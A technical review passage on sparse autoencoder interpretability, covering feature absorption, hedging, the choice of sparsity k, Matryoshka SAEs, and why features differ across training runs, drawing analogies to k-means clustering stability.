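Feature splitting occurs when one general latent in a small SAE becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with two latents for tokens that begin with L, one for the capital and one for the lower case. They don't see this as necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to find and interpret.

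Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general latent fails to activate on some inputs that contain its feature, because a more specific latent reconstructs that feature instead. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect tokens beginning with S but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The decoder column of the "short" latent contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction, and the latent's activation was large enough to compensate. When they removed that component, the "short" latent no longer affected the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published.

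Sparsity encourages absorption because absorption lets an SAE reconstruct some activations with fewer latents. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular unit vectors p and q. The token "short" always has both features, so its activation vector is p + q. An SAE with separate latents for p and q needs both to reconstruct this vector. If the second latent's atom is (p + q)/√2 instead, that latent is enough on its own. This frees a place in a TopK SAE, or reduces the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ in an SAE trained with an L1 penalty.

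The latent for p then must not fire on "short". It can meet this requirement with the encoder row p − q, which gives a score of 1 on p and 0 on p + q. This row subtracts another latent's direction, like the correction that kept a and b apart in the earlier example. The flexibility that helps an encoder compensate for missing inhibition therefore also makes absorption possible.

Matching pursuit does not help in this case. On p + q, the combined atom scores 1.41 and the separate ones score 1, so matching pursuit selects the combined atom and leaves no residual. On Gemma, Chanin's matching-pursuit SAEs showed more absorption than standard ones. Costa and colleagues found the opposite on synthetic data with 20 concepts, where standard SAEs absorbed general concepts into specific ones and matching-pursuit SAEs did not. The Gemma result is the better guide to practice, although it comes from only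 a few SAEs.

Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents to represent correlated features separately, so one latent mixes them. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two features. The second feature appeared in a fifth of the inputs that contained the first, and never without it. The latent should have represented only the first feature, but it also contained the second at about a quarter of the strength.

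Oja's rule predicts this figure. The latent's inputs are p four fifths of the time and p + q one fifth of the time. If we ignore the biases, the latent should settle on their leading eigenvector, which is proportional to p + 0.24q. When the second feature occurred mostly without the first, the latent learned a negative component of it.

| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Specific latents replace a general one | A general latent has exceptions | One latent mixes correlated features |
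| What drives it | More latents | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| When it gets worse | In wider SAEs | In wider SAEs | In narrower SAEs |

To look for hedging on Gemma-2-2b, the same researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old latents had included parts of the new latents' features, further training should remove those parts. The old decoder columns changed more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present with 65,536. In one SAE, a new latent learned to detect style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets.

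### Too few places or too many

Even an SAE with enough latents will mix features if k is too small. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with BatchTopK SAEs trained on synthetic data. The data has 50 perpendicular features whose presence is correlated, with 11 present on average. Each SAE has 50 latents, one for each feature.

| k | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | All latents mix features, and those for common features are the worst |
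| 11 | Every latent matches one feature |
| 18 | Many latents are correct, but others mix features |

With k = 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Training had therefore reduced the loss by finding a solution that was worse for interpretation. The paper proves that if k is below the true number of features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum. In a smaller test with two features present on average, an SAE that started at the correct solution moved away from it with k = 1.8. BatchTopK allows a fractional k because k is only an average.

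If there are too few places, some features that are present get no latent of their own, and the active latents can lower the error by including part of those features. Each latent takes on a positive component of features that tend to occur with its own and a negative component of features that rarely do. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of Harry Potter.

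Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at equal sparsity, but if k is too low, an SAE with the correct features will have a higher error than one with incorrect features. So the better reconstruction of BatchTopK and matching-pursuit SAEs is not in itself a reason to prefer their latents.

The damage from a low k can also persist after k is raised. When the researchers raised k from 2 to the correct 11 during training, many latents remained wrong, whereas lowering it from 20 to 11 gave the correct features.

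Nobody knows the right k for a language model. *Sparse but Wrong* estimates it from the average overlap between decoder columns. Latents that mix features share components, which increases the overlap, and on synthetic data the overlap is lowest at the correct k. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when k fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best near that value. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents per input, so their latents may well mix features.

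The estimate is rough, since on one Gemma layer the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of k. There may also be no single correct k. Some latents seemed to mix fewer features at k = 750 than at k = 200, while others seemed to mix more, perhaps because BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents. Much of the evidence on absorption, hedging and k comes from Chanin and a few co-authors, so replication by other groups would be valuable.

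A low k also leaves more latents nearly dead. In *SynthSAEBench*, the nearly dead latents described earlier became more common when the average number of active latents fell to 15, well below the average of 34 features present. This is probably because latents for common features win most of the places and also represent parts of rarer features, leaving the latents for those rarer features little to reconstruct, though this is an inference. The limited number of places does not explain the change by itself, because if the 4,096 latents shared the places equally, each would still activate about 3,700 times in the million samples used for the count.

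### Pushing the runner-up away

Lei Xu, Adam Krzyżak and Erkki Oja introduced rival-penalized competitive learning in 1993 to find the number of clusters in a dataset by driving out surplus units. The nearest unit moves toward the input as usual, and the second-nearest, its rival, moves away at a much lower rate. The full method also handicaps units that win often, much as a conscience mechanism does.

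Suppose the data form clusters at 0 and 2, with unit A at 0, unit B at 2 and a surplus unit C at 2.5. This example ignores the handicap and uses a learning rate of 0.1 for winners and 0.002 for rivals. Whenever the input is 2, B wins and C moves away by 0.2% of its distance from 2. After about 700 such inputs, C is farther from 2 than A is, so A becomes the rival and C stops moving. Counting the units that remain near the data then gives the number of clusters, which is two. B is also the rival for inputs at 0, so it settles at about 2.04 instead of 2. If the rival's rate were as high as the winner's, B would never settle, so the method depends on keeping the penalty small.

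Absorption resembles rival-penalized learning in that one unit ends up handling an input that two could have shared. On the token "short", the general latent for "starts with S" is like a rival of the specific one, and training turns the general latent's encoder row away from that token.

Sparse autoencoders differ from clustering in what their inputs contain. In clustering, each input belongs to one cluster, so a second unit that responds to it is redundant. Features in language often occur together, and many form hierarchies in which the specific feature never appears without the general one. The token "short", for example, begins with S, so both latents ought to respond. Absorption would be the right answer in clustering, because a k-means prototype for "short" would sit at p + q, where the absorbing latent's atom points.

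The mechanisms also differ. Rival-penalized learning moves a unit's only vector and eventually removes the unit from the competition. Absorption changes the general latent's encoder row but leaves its decoder column in place, and the latent stays active on most of its inputs. Ordinary TopK training also doesn't penalize a runner-up that misses the top k.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* adds such a penalty, an L1 term on each input's positive activations that miss the top k. The term applies only to latents that make the top k for at least one input in the batch, because it would otherwise push latents that never win further toward death. Unlike the 1993 rule, the penalty affects many losing latents at once and lowers their scores without directly moving their atoms.

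The researchers measured how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. With k = 32, the average score rose from 0.35 to 0.47 on one vision model and from 0.50 to 0.53 on another, with no loss in reconstruction. But this measure cannot detect absorption, because it leaves out images that should activate the latent but don't. If concepts in the images form hierarchies, the penalty might even encourage general latents to stay inactive where specific ones win.

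### Matryoshka SAEs and their cost

The best-known response to absorption is to make general latents useful on their own. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once. For example, the first 128 latents might have to reconstruct the input alone, then the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all the dictionaries. If the smallest dictionary contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short", silencing the general latent on "short" raises that dictionary's error. In Chanin's comparison on Gemma-2-2b, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption.

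They also had the worst reconstruction. The same pattern appears in *SynthSAEBench*, where Matryoshka SAEs detected the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Their highest average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained with the correct labels.

An SAE can detect features well and still have the wrong decoder directions. A commenter on *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a post about a later attempt at the benchmark, noted that the new SAEs had impressive F1 scores but decoder directions that were still well off. The commenter asked whether hedging was the cause. Hedging is a plausible cause, because the SAEs had a quarter as many latents as features.

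Hedging is the main drawback of the Matryoshka design, because its early levels are in effect very narrow SAEs. In the single-latent example, the first level would favor p + 0.24q over p. Absorption pushes the encoder row the other way, toward p − q, so the two errors can partly cancel. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso use this cancellation in a balanced Matryoshka SAE, which gives each level's loss its own weight. On synthetic data with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave nearly perfect latents.

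SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b with each level given about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one did better on several tests than both ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and SAEs without nesting, and their absorption stayed low. But one set of weights can't cancel both errors for every latent, since the right balance depends on how often each pair of features occurs together.

Nesting can also distort the relations between specific features. In Costa and colleagues' 20-concept test, Matryoshka SAEs separated general concepts from specific ones, but the features they learned for specific concepts under the same general concept contained negative components of each other. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not guarantee that the same features will recur in another training run or at another sparsity.

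## Why do two training runs find different features?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations, in the same order and with the same settings, can still learn mostly different features because their random starting weights differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and found that they shared only 30% of their features.

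Two training runs might find different features because several dictionaries are exactly tied for the lowest loss, in which case even a perfect optimizer would have to pick one arbitrarily. Training might also get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss although a better dictionary exists. Or the runs might still be converging when researchers compare them, which is the only case where longer training would help.

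### Matching latents between runs

The latents of an SAE have no meaningful order, so researchers have to pair them up before they can compare two runs. They usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two decoder columns. The simplest rule pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other run, but several latents can then have the same partner. Suppose that run A has latents at 0° and 20° in a plane, and run B has latents at 5° and 90°. Both latents in A are closest to the one at 5°, and their average similarity is 0.98. If each latent in B can have only one partner, the best pairing matches 0° with 5° and 20° with 90°, and the average falls to 0.67.

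The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, but it is slow for large dictionaries. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose worked, needed eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory to match SAEs with 131,000 latents. In practice, the simpler rule gives nearly the same answer. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the sets of features matched by the two rules overlapped by 98%.

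Most studies count two latents as the same feature if their cosine is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of at most 46°. This is far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions to a given latent typically has a cosine of only about 0.15. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test than most. They match latents once by encoder rows and once by decoder columns, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give the same partner with a cosine above 0.7. They chose 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the latents on which the two matchings disagree. The right value can depend on the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used 0.7 for SAEs on GPT-2 but 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2.

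Other studies report the mean similarity of all the matched pairs, which can hide large differences:

| Similarities after matching | Mean | Share above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 75% at 0.95 and 25% at 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 50% at 0.95 and 50% at 0.65 | 0.80 | 50% |

Some of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from comparing the mean similarity of matched features with the share of features that match closely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models and describes this as high consistency. A mean that high is compatible with a low share of strict matches.

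A mean similarity also needs a baseline, because even a random direction has a best match that is somewhat similar to it. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* calculates this baseline from the statistics of random unit vectors, to within 0.03% of the measured values. In one of Liu's experiments, with 128-dimensional activations, the baseline is about 0.30. A mean of 0.35 would be only slightly above chance there, but far above it in 768 dimensions.

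Two latents can also have similar decoder columns but respond to different inputs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) therefore compares activations as well as directions. On the vision model CLIP, pairing latents by decoder direction and pairing them by the images that activate them gave the same ranking of architectures by consistency.

### How much do two runs share?

For their main experiments, Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M. Two of these runs shared 42% of their features, but an earlier EleutherAI post reported 53% for SAEs of the same size on the same layer.

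About 35% of the latents in a run had no match in any of the other eight runs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would have no match in any of the eight. Some features must therefore recur in most runs, while others hardly ever do.

Many features found in one run but missing from another are interpretable. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Using that description, a language model predicted with 86.5% accuracy which texts would activate it. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something unrelated. On average, though, features found in more runs had better explanations.

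Features overlapped less between runs when the SAEs were wider or had a larger k. Longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that absorption is not the main cause of the differences between runs, because absorption gets worse with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of narrower ReLU SAEs had found that over 90% of latents recurred across runs.

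To measure how often each feature recurs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on a middle layer of GPT-2, varying only the starting weights. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder column whose cosine similarity to that latent's own was at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%.

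| SAE on GPT-2 | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

TopK and BatchTopK features are almost equally reproducible, so selecting active features across a batch instead of for each input has little effect on reproducibility. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty learn much more reproducible features but explain less of the variance. TopK was also less reproducible than L1 and Group Bias Adaptation in the three-seed comparison by Chen and colleagues.

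In a typical dictionary, half of the latents recur in almost every training run, a tenth recur in almost none, and the rest recur in some. At k = 64, about 38% of the latents are in this middle group, neither stable nor unstable.

These recurring features reflect what the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatic explanations of the latents could still get high scores, so the problem was visible when comparing features across runs but not in the interpretability scores.

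### Four clusters and three prototypes

Users of k-means have faced the same question for decades, and many choose the number of clusters by checking which number gives the most consistent results. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews the theory behind this practice, starting from a theorem that Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál published in 2006. The theorem concerns an ideal k-means that always finds a solution with the lowest possible error. Two runs on different samples agree more and more closely as the samples grow if only one solution has that error, but they keep disagreeing however much data they get if several solutions have it.

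Suppose the data form four tight, equally large clusters at the corners of a unit square, and k-means has three prototypes. Two corners then have to share a prototype, which sits halfway between them.

| Corners that share a prototype | Number of solutions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighboring corners | 4 | 0.125 |
| Two opposite corners | 2 | 0.25 |

The four solutions in the first row are equally good, one for each side of the square. If two perfect runs each pick one at random, they agree one time in four. Runs that disagree may still share a prototype. For example, if one run merges the top corners and the other merges the left corners, both have a prototype at the bottom right. On average, two runs share five twelfths of their prototypes.

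If the top side is slightly shorter than the others, merging the top corners becomes the only best solution, and two perfect runs always agree, even though three is still the wrong number of prototypes and one prototype still represents two clusters. Von Luxburg calls this conclusion "distressing", since it means that perfect agreement can depend on small asymmetries in the data rather than on finding the right clusters.

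Ordinary k-means can also end up with two opposite corners sharing a prototype. Each of those corners is 0.71 from the shared prototype and 1 from the nearest other prototype, so no input is reassigned and the run is stuck in a local minimum with twice the lowest error.

Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009) explain in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* how the starting positions of the prototypes determine where a k-means run ends. If the clusters are well separated and each has at least one prototype at the start, the prototypes tend to stay in their clusters, so the number that start in each cluster determines the result. They prove this for two bell-shaped clusters on a line. With two prototypes, one starting near each cluster, every run ends in the same place. If there is a third prototype that is equally likely to start in either cluster, half the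 runs split the left cluster and half split the right one.

Von Luxburg distinguishes jumps like this from "jittering", in which the same solution shifts slightly from one sample to another, and expects jumps to matter more. The SAE results look like jumps, because Paulo and Belrose found two separate groups of latents, one with close counterparts and one with poor ones. Jittering would have lowered all the similarities a little.

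The theory also suggests that a dictionary with more latents than it needs will be less reproducible, because the extra latents can end up in different places in different runs. This fits the effect of width. But von Luxburg warns that the results apply to around ten clusters rather than a hundred, and SAEs have thousands of latents, so the analogy is more useful for suggesting causes than for predicting how many features two SAEs will share.

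### Is the training simply unfinished?

Reconstruction loss is a poor guide to whether an SAE's features have settled. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass over the data), but the decoder columns of different runs kept growing more similar for over 1,000 epochs. Their mean similarity leveled off at 0.73, about 2.4 times the chance level.

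Liu found the same gap between the two timescales on Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. On one layer of the largest model, SAEs of very different widths all reached reproducibility of 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level after enough training. Some of the limit that width seemed to impose on reproducibility therefore came from stopping training too early. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case, in which reconstruction looked finished after limited training while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training made the decoder columns agree, but agreement between the latents' activations lagged behind.

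The delay probably arises partly because the loss and the similarity score weight latents differently, though this is an inference. A latent that is active on one token in 100,000 barely affects the average reconstruction error, but counts as much as any other in the average similarity. The loss can therefore look flat while thousands of rare latents are still changing.

More training reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then leveled off at about 8%, only slightly below the 9.8% at a billion tokens. The share of stable features was still growing at 10 billion tokens, but at a slowing rate. For SAEs trained on a billion tokens or fewer, unfinished training probably explains a good part of the intermediate group but little of the unstable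 one.

Agreement early in training can also be misleading. When Liu resampled dead latents, the similarity between runs jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below that of SAEs without resampling. Resampling points new latents toward inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, and two SAEs early in training are likely to reconstruct the same inputs badly. Many latents in both runs may therefore have restarted in nearly the same directions, although Liu's results do not establish this.

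### Ties and near-ties

In the square, ties come from the symmetry of the data. A TopK SAE can also have ties because it has too much freedom. Suppose that every input is a combination of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with coefficients of zero or more, and that the SAE has two latents with k = 2. Compare two dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Code for (0.8, 0.6) | Error | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 1.4 |
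| (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) | 1.6 and 1.99 | 0 | 3.6 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every such input perfectly, so TopK training doesn't favor either. But their first atoms have a cosine of only 0.5, so they count as different features under the usual rule. An L1 penalty favors the first dictionary because it needs much less activation. A smaller k also favors it. If k is 1 and some inputs contain only the first feature, the atom (0.5, −0.87) leaves three quarters of their squared length unexplained. This example is an inference, but it agrees with the table of GPT-2 results, where features were more reproducible with an L1 penalty or a smaller k.

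Song and colleagues give conditions under which sparsity forces two TopK SAEs to learn the same dictionary, except for the order and scale of the atoms. The conditions are that both SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly, the data contain enough different combinations of features, and no two codes with at most k active latents give the same reconstruction. In a wide SAE, this last condition requires any 2k atoms to be linearly independent, so 2k can't exceed the number of dimensions.

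Real SAEs are far from meeting these conditions. The TopK SAEs on GPT-2 leave about 11% of the variance unexplained at k = 64. The theorem's sufficient sample contains k·C(n, k)² inputs for n latents, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. With 16,384 latents and k = 64, that is more than 10³⁶⁰ inputs. A smaller sample might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Song and colleagues also used synthetic data with known features to test the effect of width. When the SAE had as many latents as there were features and the correct k, TopK recovered the features almost perfectly, with a mean similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an SAE with an L1 penalty. The order was reversed on GPT-2. Nobody knows the number of features in a language model or the right k, so researchers can't match an SAE to them.

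With 160 latents for 80 features, the best-matching latents had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the mean similarity between two runs was only 0.77. The first figure includes only the best match for each true feature, which leaves out 80 of the 160 latents, while the second includes them all. If the good latents also match each other across runs at about 0.95, the surplus latents must average about 0.6. These surplus latents correspond to the third prototype in Bubeck and colleagues' example. Using too few latents was no better, since 80 latents for 800 features gave a similarity of 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between runs.

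The lowest stability among the published results comes from a very large k. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents at each of three values of k on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia 70M. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3.4% at k = 256.

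Dead latents do not fully explain the drop at k = 256. They made up 69% of the latents, but excluding them raises the stable share only to about 16%. Adjusting the cut-off to the chance level at each k did not close the gap either. The reason may be that the SAE can represent an input in many nearly equivalent ways, because at k = 256, 2k equals the number of dimensions, which is the limit the uniqueness theorem allows, though this is an inference. Training that leaves over two thirds of the latents dead has also gone wrong in other ways, so the result is a poor guide to SAEs with a large k in general.

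### A dictionary pooled from many runs

A dictionary without unstable features should reconstruct noticeably better if those features came from runs stuck in bad local minima, but about equally well if they came from near-ties. In a relevant experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder columns from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 features that recurred most often. They then trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

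The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. A handful of source runs gave most of the benefit. On four standard tests, the pooled SAE did slightly better than an ordinary SAE on two and slightly worse on the other two. An SAE built from the features that recurred least often explained less variance than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training.

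Two training runs probably find different features because the loss has many minima with almost the same value, and the starting weights decide which one a run reaches. An ordinary run's loss is barely higher when it ends up with its own set of unstable features, so training only weakly favors the common ones. Exact ties between minima are unlikely because real activations are rarely symmetric.

The square shows why pooling works. Each corner has its own prototype in two of the four best solutions, while the midpoint of each side is a prototype in only one. Collecting prototypes from many runs and keeping the most frequent therefore selects the corners, which are the real clusters. With only three prototypes, one corner is left out. Further training then moves one prototype from its corner to the midpoint of a side, which reduces the error, but prototypes at midpoints recur less often. Gerasimov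 and colleagues similarly found that brief training made some of the pooled features less likely to recur, and they conclude that unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

Pooling avoids the trade-off between stability and reconstruction that comes with changing the sparsity rule, but it requires several full training runs. Other methods are meant to make a single run more reproducible.

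### Different bases for one subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. Two runs might recover the same important subspace but span it with different directions.

Two findings suggest that unstable features from different runs lie in a shared low-dimensional subspace. The unstable features in a run have an effective rank of about 60% of the full 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable features. The main directions of the unstable features in one run also describe the unstable features in another run nearly as well as that run's own main directions do. The comparison with the run's own directions matters because a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would already capture 60% of an average direction. Even so, the subspace has over 450 dimensions, which leaves room for many different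 dictionaries.

The other evidence is a synthetic test with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lie in a single plane, and each input is the sum of eight features. The 80 features outside the plane recurred in almost every run, while the 20 in it recurred only about a quarter of the time.

Rotation within a plane can't explain this by itself. Suppose each of two runs covers the plane with four evenly spaced directions. However the two sets are rotated, every direction in one lies within 45° of a direction in the other. The cosine of 45° is 0.707, which meets the cut-off, so all four count as matches. Because their latents fell below the cut-off so often, the SAEs must have placed very few latents in the plane or learned latents that point partly out of it. This inference from the geometry suggests that the synthetic SAEs mixed the confined features with others instead of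 just choosing different axes for them.

Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their model demonstrates one possible mechanism and does not prove that it produces every unstable feature in a language model. The shared subspace is well supported as a description of the unstable features on GPT-2, but less certain as an explanation of how they arise.

### Which features recur?

On GPT-2, unstable features matter less than stable ones. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. To allow for this difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the language model's ability to predict the next token from it.

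Stable and unstable features also differ in content. Automatic explanations of unstable features often describe spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while those of stable features more often describe phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features 88% of the time from the explanations alone.

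How often a latent fires only partly predicts whether it recurs across runs. In Paulo and Belrose's runs, the most frequent latents recurred in every run and the rarest in none, but many latents without a match were more active than the average latent matched in every run.

Lim and colleagues looked for a better predictor of a latent's stability that needs only one run. They tested six statistics, including how often a latent is active, how strongly, and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder column and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 61% for frequency and 87% for all six statistics together. A predictor fitted on Pythia 70M worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2,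 it did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics to suit that model.

Crowded latents were more likely than isolated ones to recur across runs, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They thought every run would find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. The k-means results also suggest that crowded latents should recur less often, since prototypes become crowded when several of them split one cluster.

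In a crowded region, some direction is more likely to exceed the cut-off by chance, so the matches might have been accidental. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing activations. A stable latent's activations had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of its best match, and a correlation of at most 0.03 with those of its second-best match. The agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so the matches are real. The shared-subspace account could still hold, because it concerns the features that fail to match.

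Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run has to represent. Another possibility is that isolated latents have learned less. A latent that has barely moved from its random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to its neighbors and has no counterpart in other runs. If so, the six statistics should predict stability best early in training, when more latents are in this state. The results fit this prediction, with 94% of pairs ranked correctly after 50 million tokens and 87% after a billion. This second explanation is an inference, and tracking how far each latent moves from its starting direction would test it.

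In all of these studies, every run used the same data in the same order. In competitive learning, the order of the inputs also affects the result, so runs with different orders might share even fewer features.

### Does a feature have to recur to be real?

Paulo and Belrose argue that an SAE offers a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a list of the features the network truly uses. *PhysSAE* (2026) takes a similar view of SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations. Its runs had a mean similarity of about 0.35, and it describes the results as different but equally valid decompositions.

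Leask and colleagues raise a more basic objection by questioning whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning features that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing SAEs of different widths. They took latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents on GPT-2 and added them one at a time to an SAE with 768. Latents without a close match in the smaller SAE, such as one that responded to the phrase "make sure", tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something.

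A second SAE, trained on the decoder columns of a large first one, was used to test whether latents can be broken down. It represented a latent for Albert Einstein as a combination of directions for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of the component directions, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Sparsity encourages SAEs to learn latents for combinations because fewer latents then need to be active. For example, an SAE can represent three colors and three shapes with six latents, two of them active at a time, or with nine latents, one for each combination, and only one active at a time.

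According to Paulo and Belrose, the ReLU SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied shared over 90% of their latents between seeds. Features can therefore recur reliably without being basic units. A feature that is missing from one run may also still be useful, since it may be missing only because another dictionary reconstructs the activations equally well.

Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity, because published explanations of an SAE's latents, and the results of steering a model with one latent, should not depend on a single seed. They acknowledge that consistent features can still misrepresent what the network does.

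Selecting SAEs for consistency alone would be risky because some errors are reproducible. A latent that mixes two correlated features will mix them in every run, since the proportions depend on the data, not the seed. On GPT-2, a smaller k made features more stable. However, *Sparse but Wrong* found that a k below the true number of features makes latents mix them. The perfect runs on the slightly uneven square all make the mistake of merging the same two corners.

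The results on GPT-2 don't support the strongest version of either position. About half the features recur in nearly every run, carry most of the reconstruction and largely vanish when the network's weights are random, so they are hard to dismiss as arbitrary. But some researchers hoped to use SAEs to list every feature in a model, for example to check that it will never lie, and a single run is not enough for that. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, each new SAE contained thousands of latents that were in none of the other eight, and some had clear meanings.

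## Which training changes make feature sets more reproducible?

Longer training makes an SAE's features more reproducible, but some stay unstable no matter how long it lasts. Pooling features from several runs also helps, but it requires training several SAEs. Other methods restrict what a single run can learn by constraining where the atoms can point, how the encoder relates to the decoder, how large the weights grow, the order of the latents, or the text the SAE trains on. Several of these restrictions increase agreement between runs, but in one prominent case most of the agreement came from giving every run the same starting point.

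### Atoms built from data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each atom to be a weighted average of activation vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Every atom then lies in the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. Learning a weight for each of millions of vectors is impractical, so they run k-means and use weighted averages of its centroids instead. A relaxed version lets each atom move a small distance outside the hull.

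On the vision model DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the mean similarity of matched atoms from 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.93. The variance explained barely changed, from 89.5% to 89.3%. Two older factorization methods were just as stable but explained only 67% and 55% of the variance.

The classical counterpart is k-medoids, which requires every prototype to be an actual data point. In the earlier example of four clusters in a square, k-medoids with three prototypes can't put one halfway between two corners, so it picks three of the four corners. Two runs that pick at random share three quarters of their prototypes on average, compared with five twelfths under k-means. But the mean squared error doubles, from 0.125 to 0.25, and one cluster still has no prototype of its own.

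The archetypal constraint is looser. The midpoint of a side lies in the convex hull, so all four of the best k-means solutions remain available and still tied. The constraint does remove some ties that come from too much freedom. For example, when every input was a combination of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the atom (0.5, −0.87) fitted as well as (1, 0), but it lies outside the range of the data. These examples suggest that the constraint should help somewhat, but a jump from 0.54 to 0.93 is surprisingly large.

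### The same start in every run

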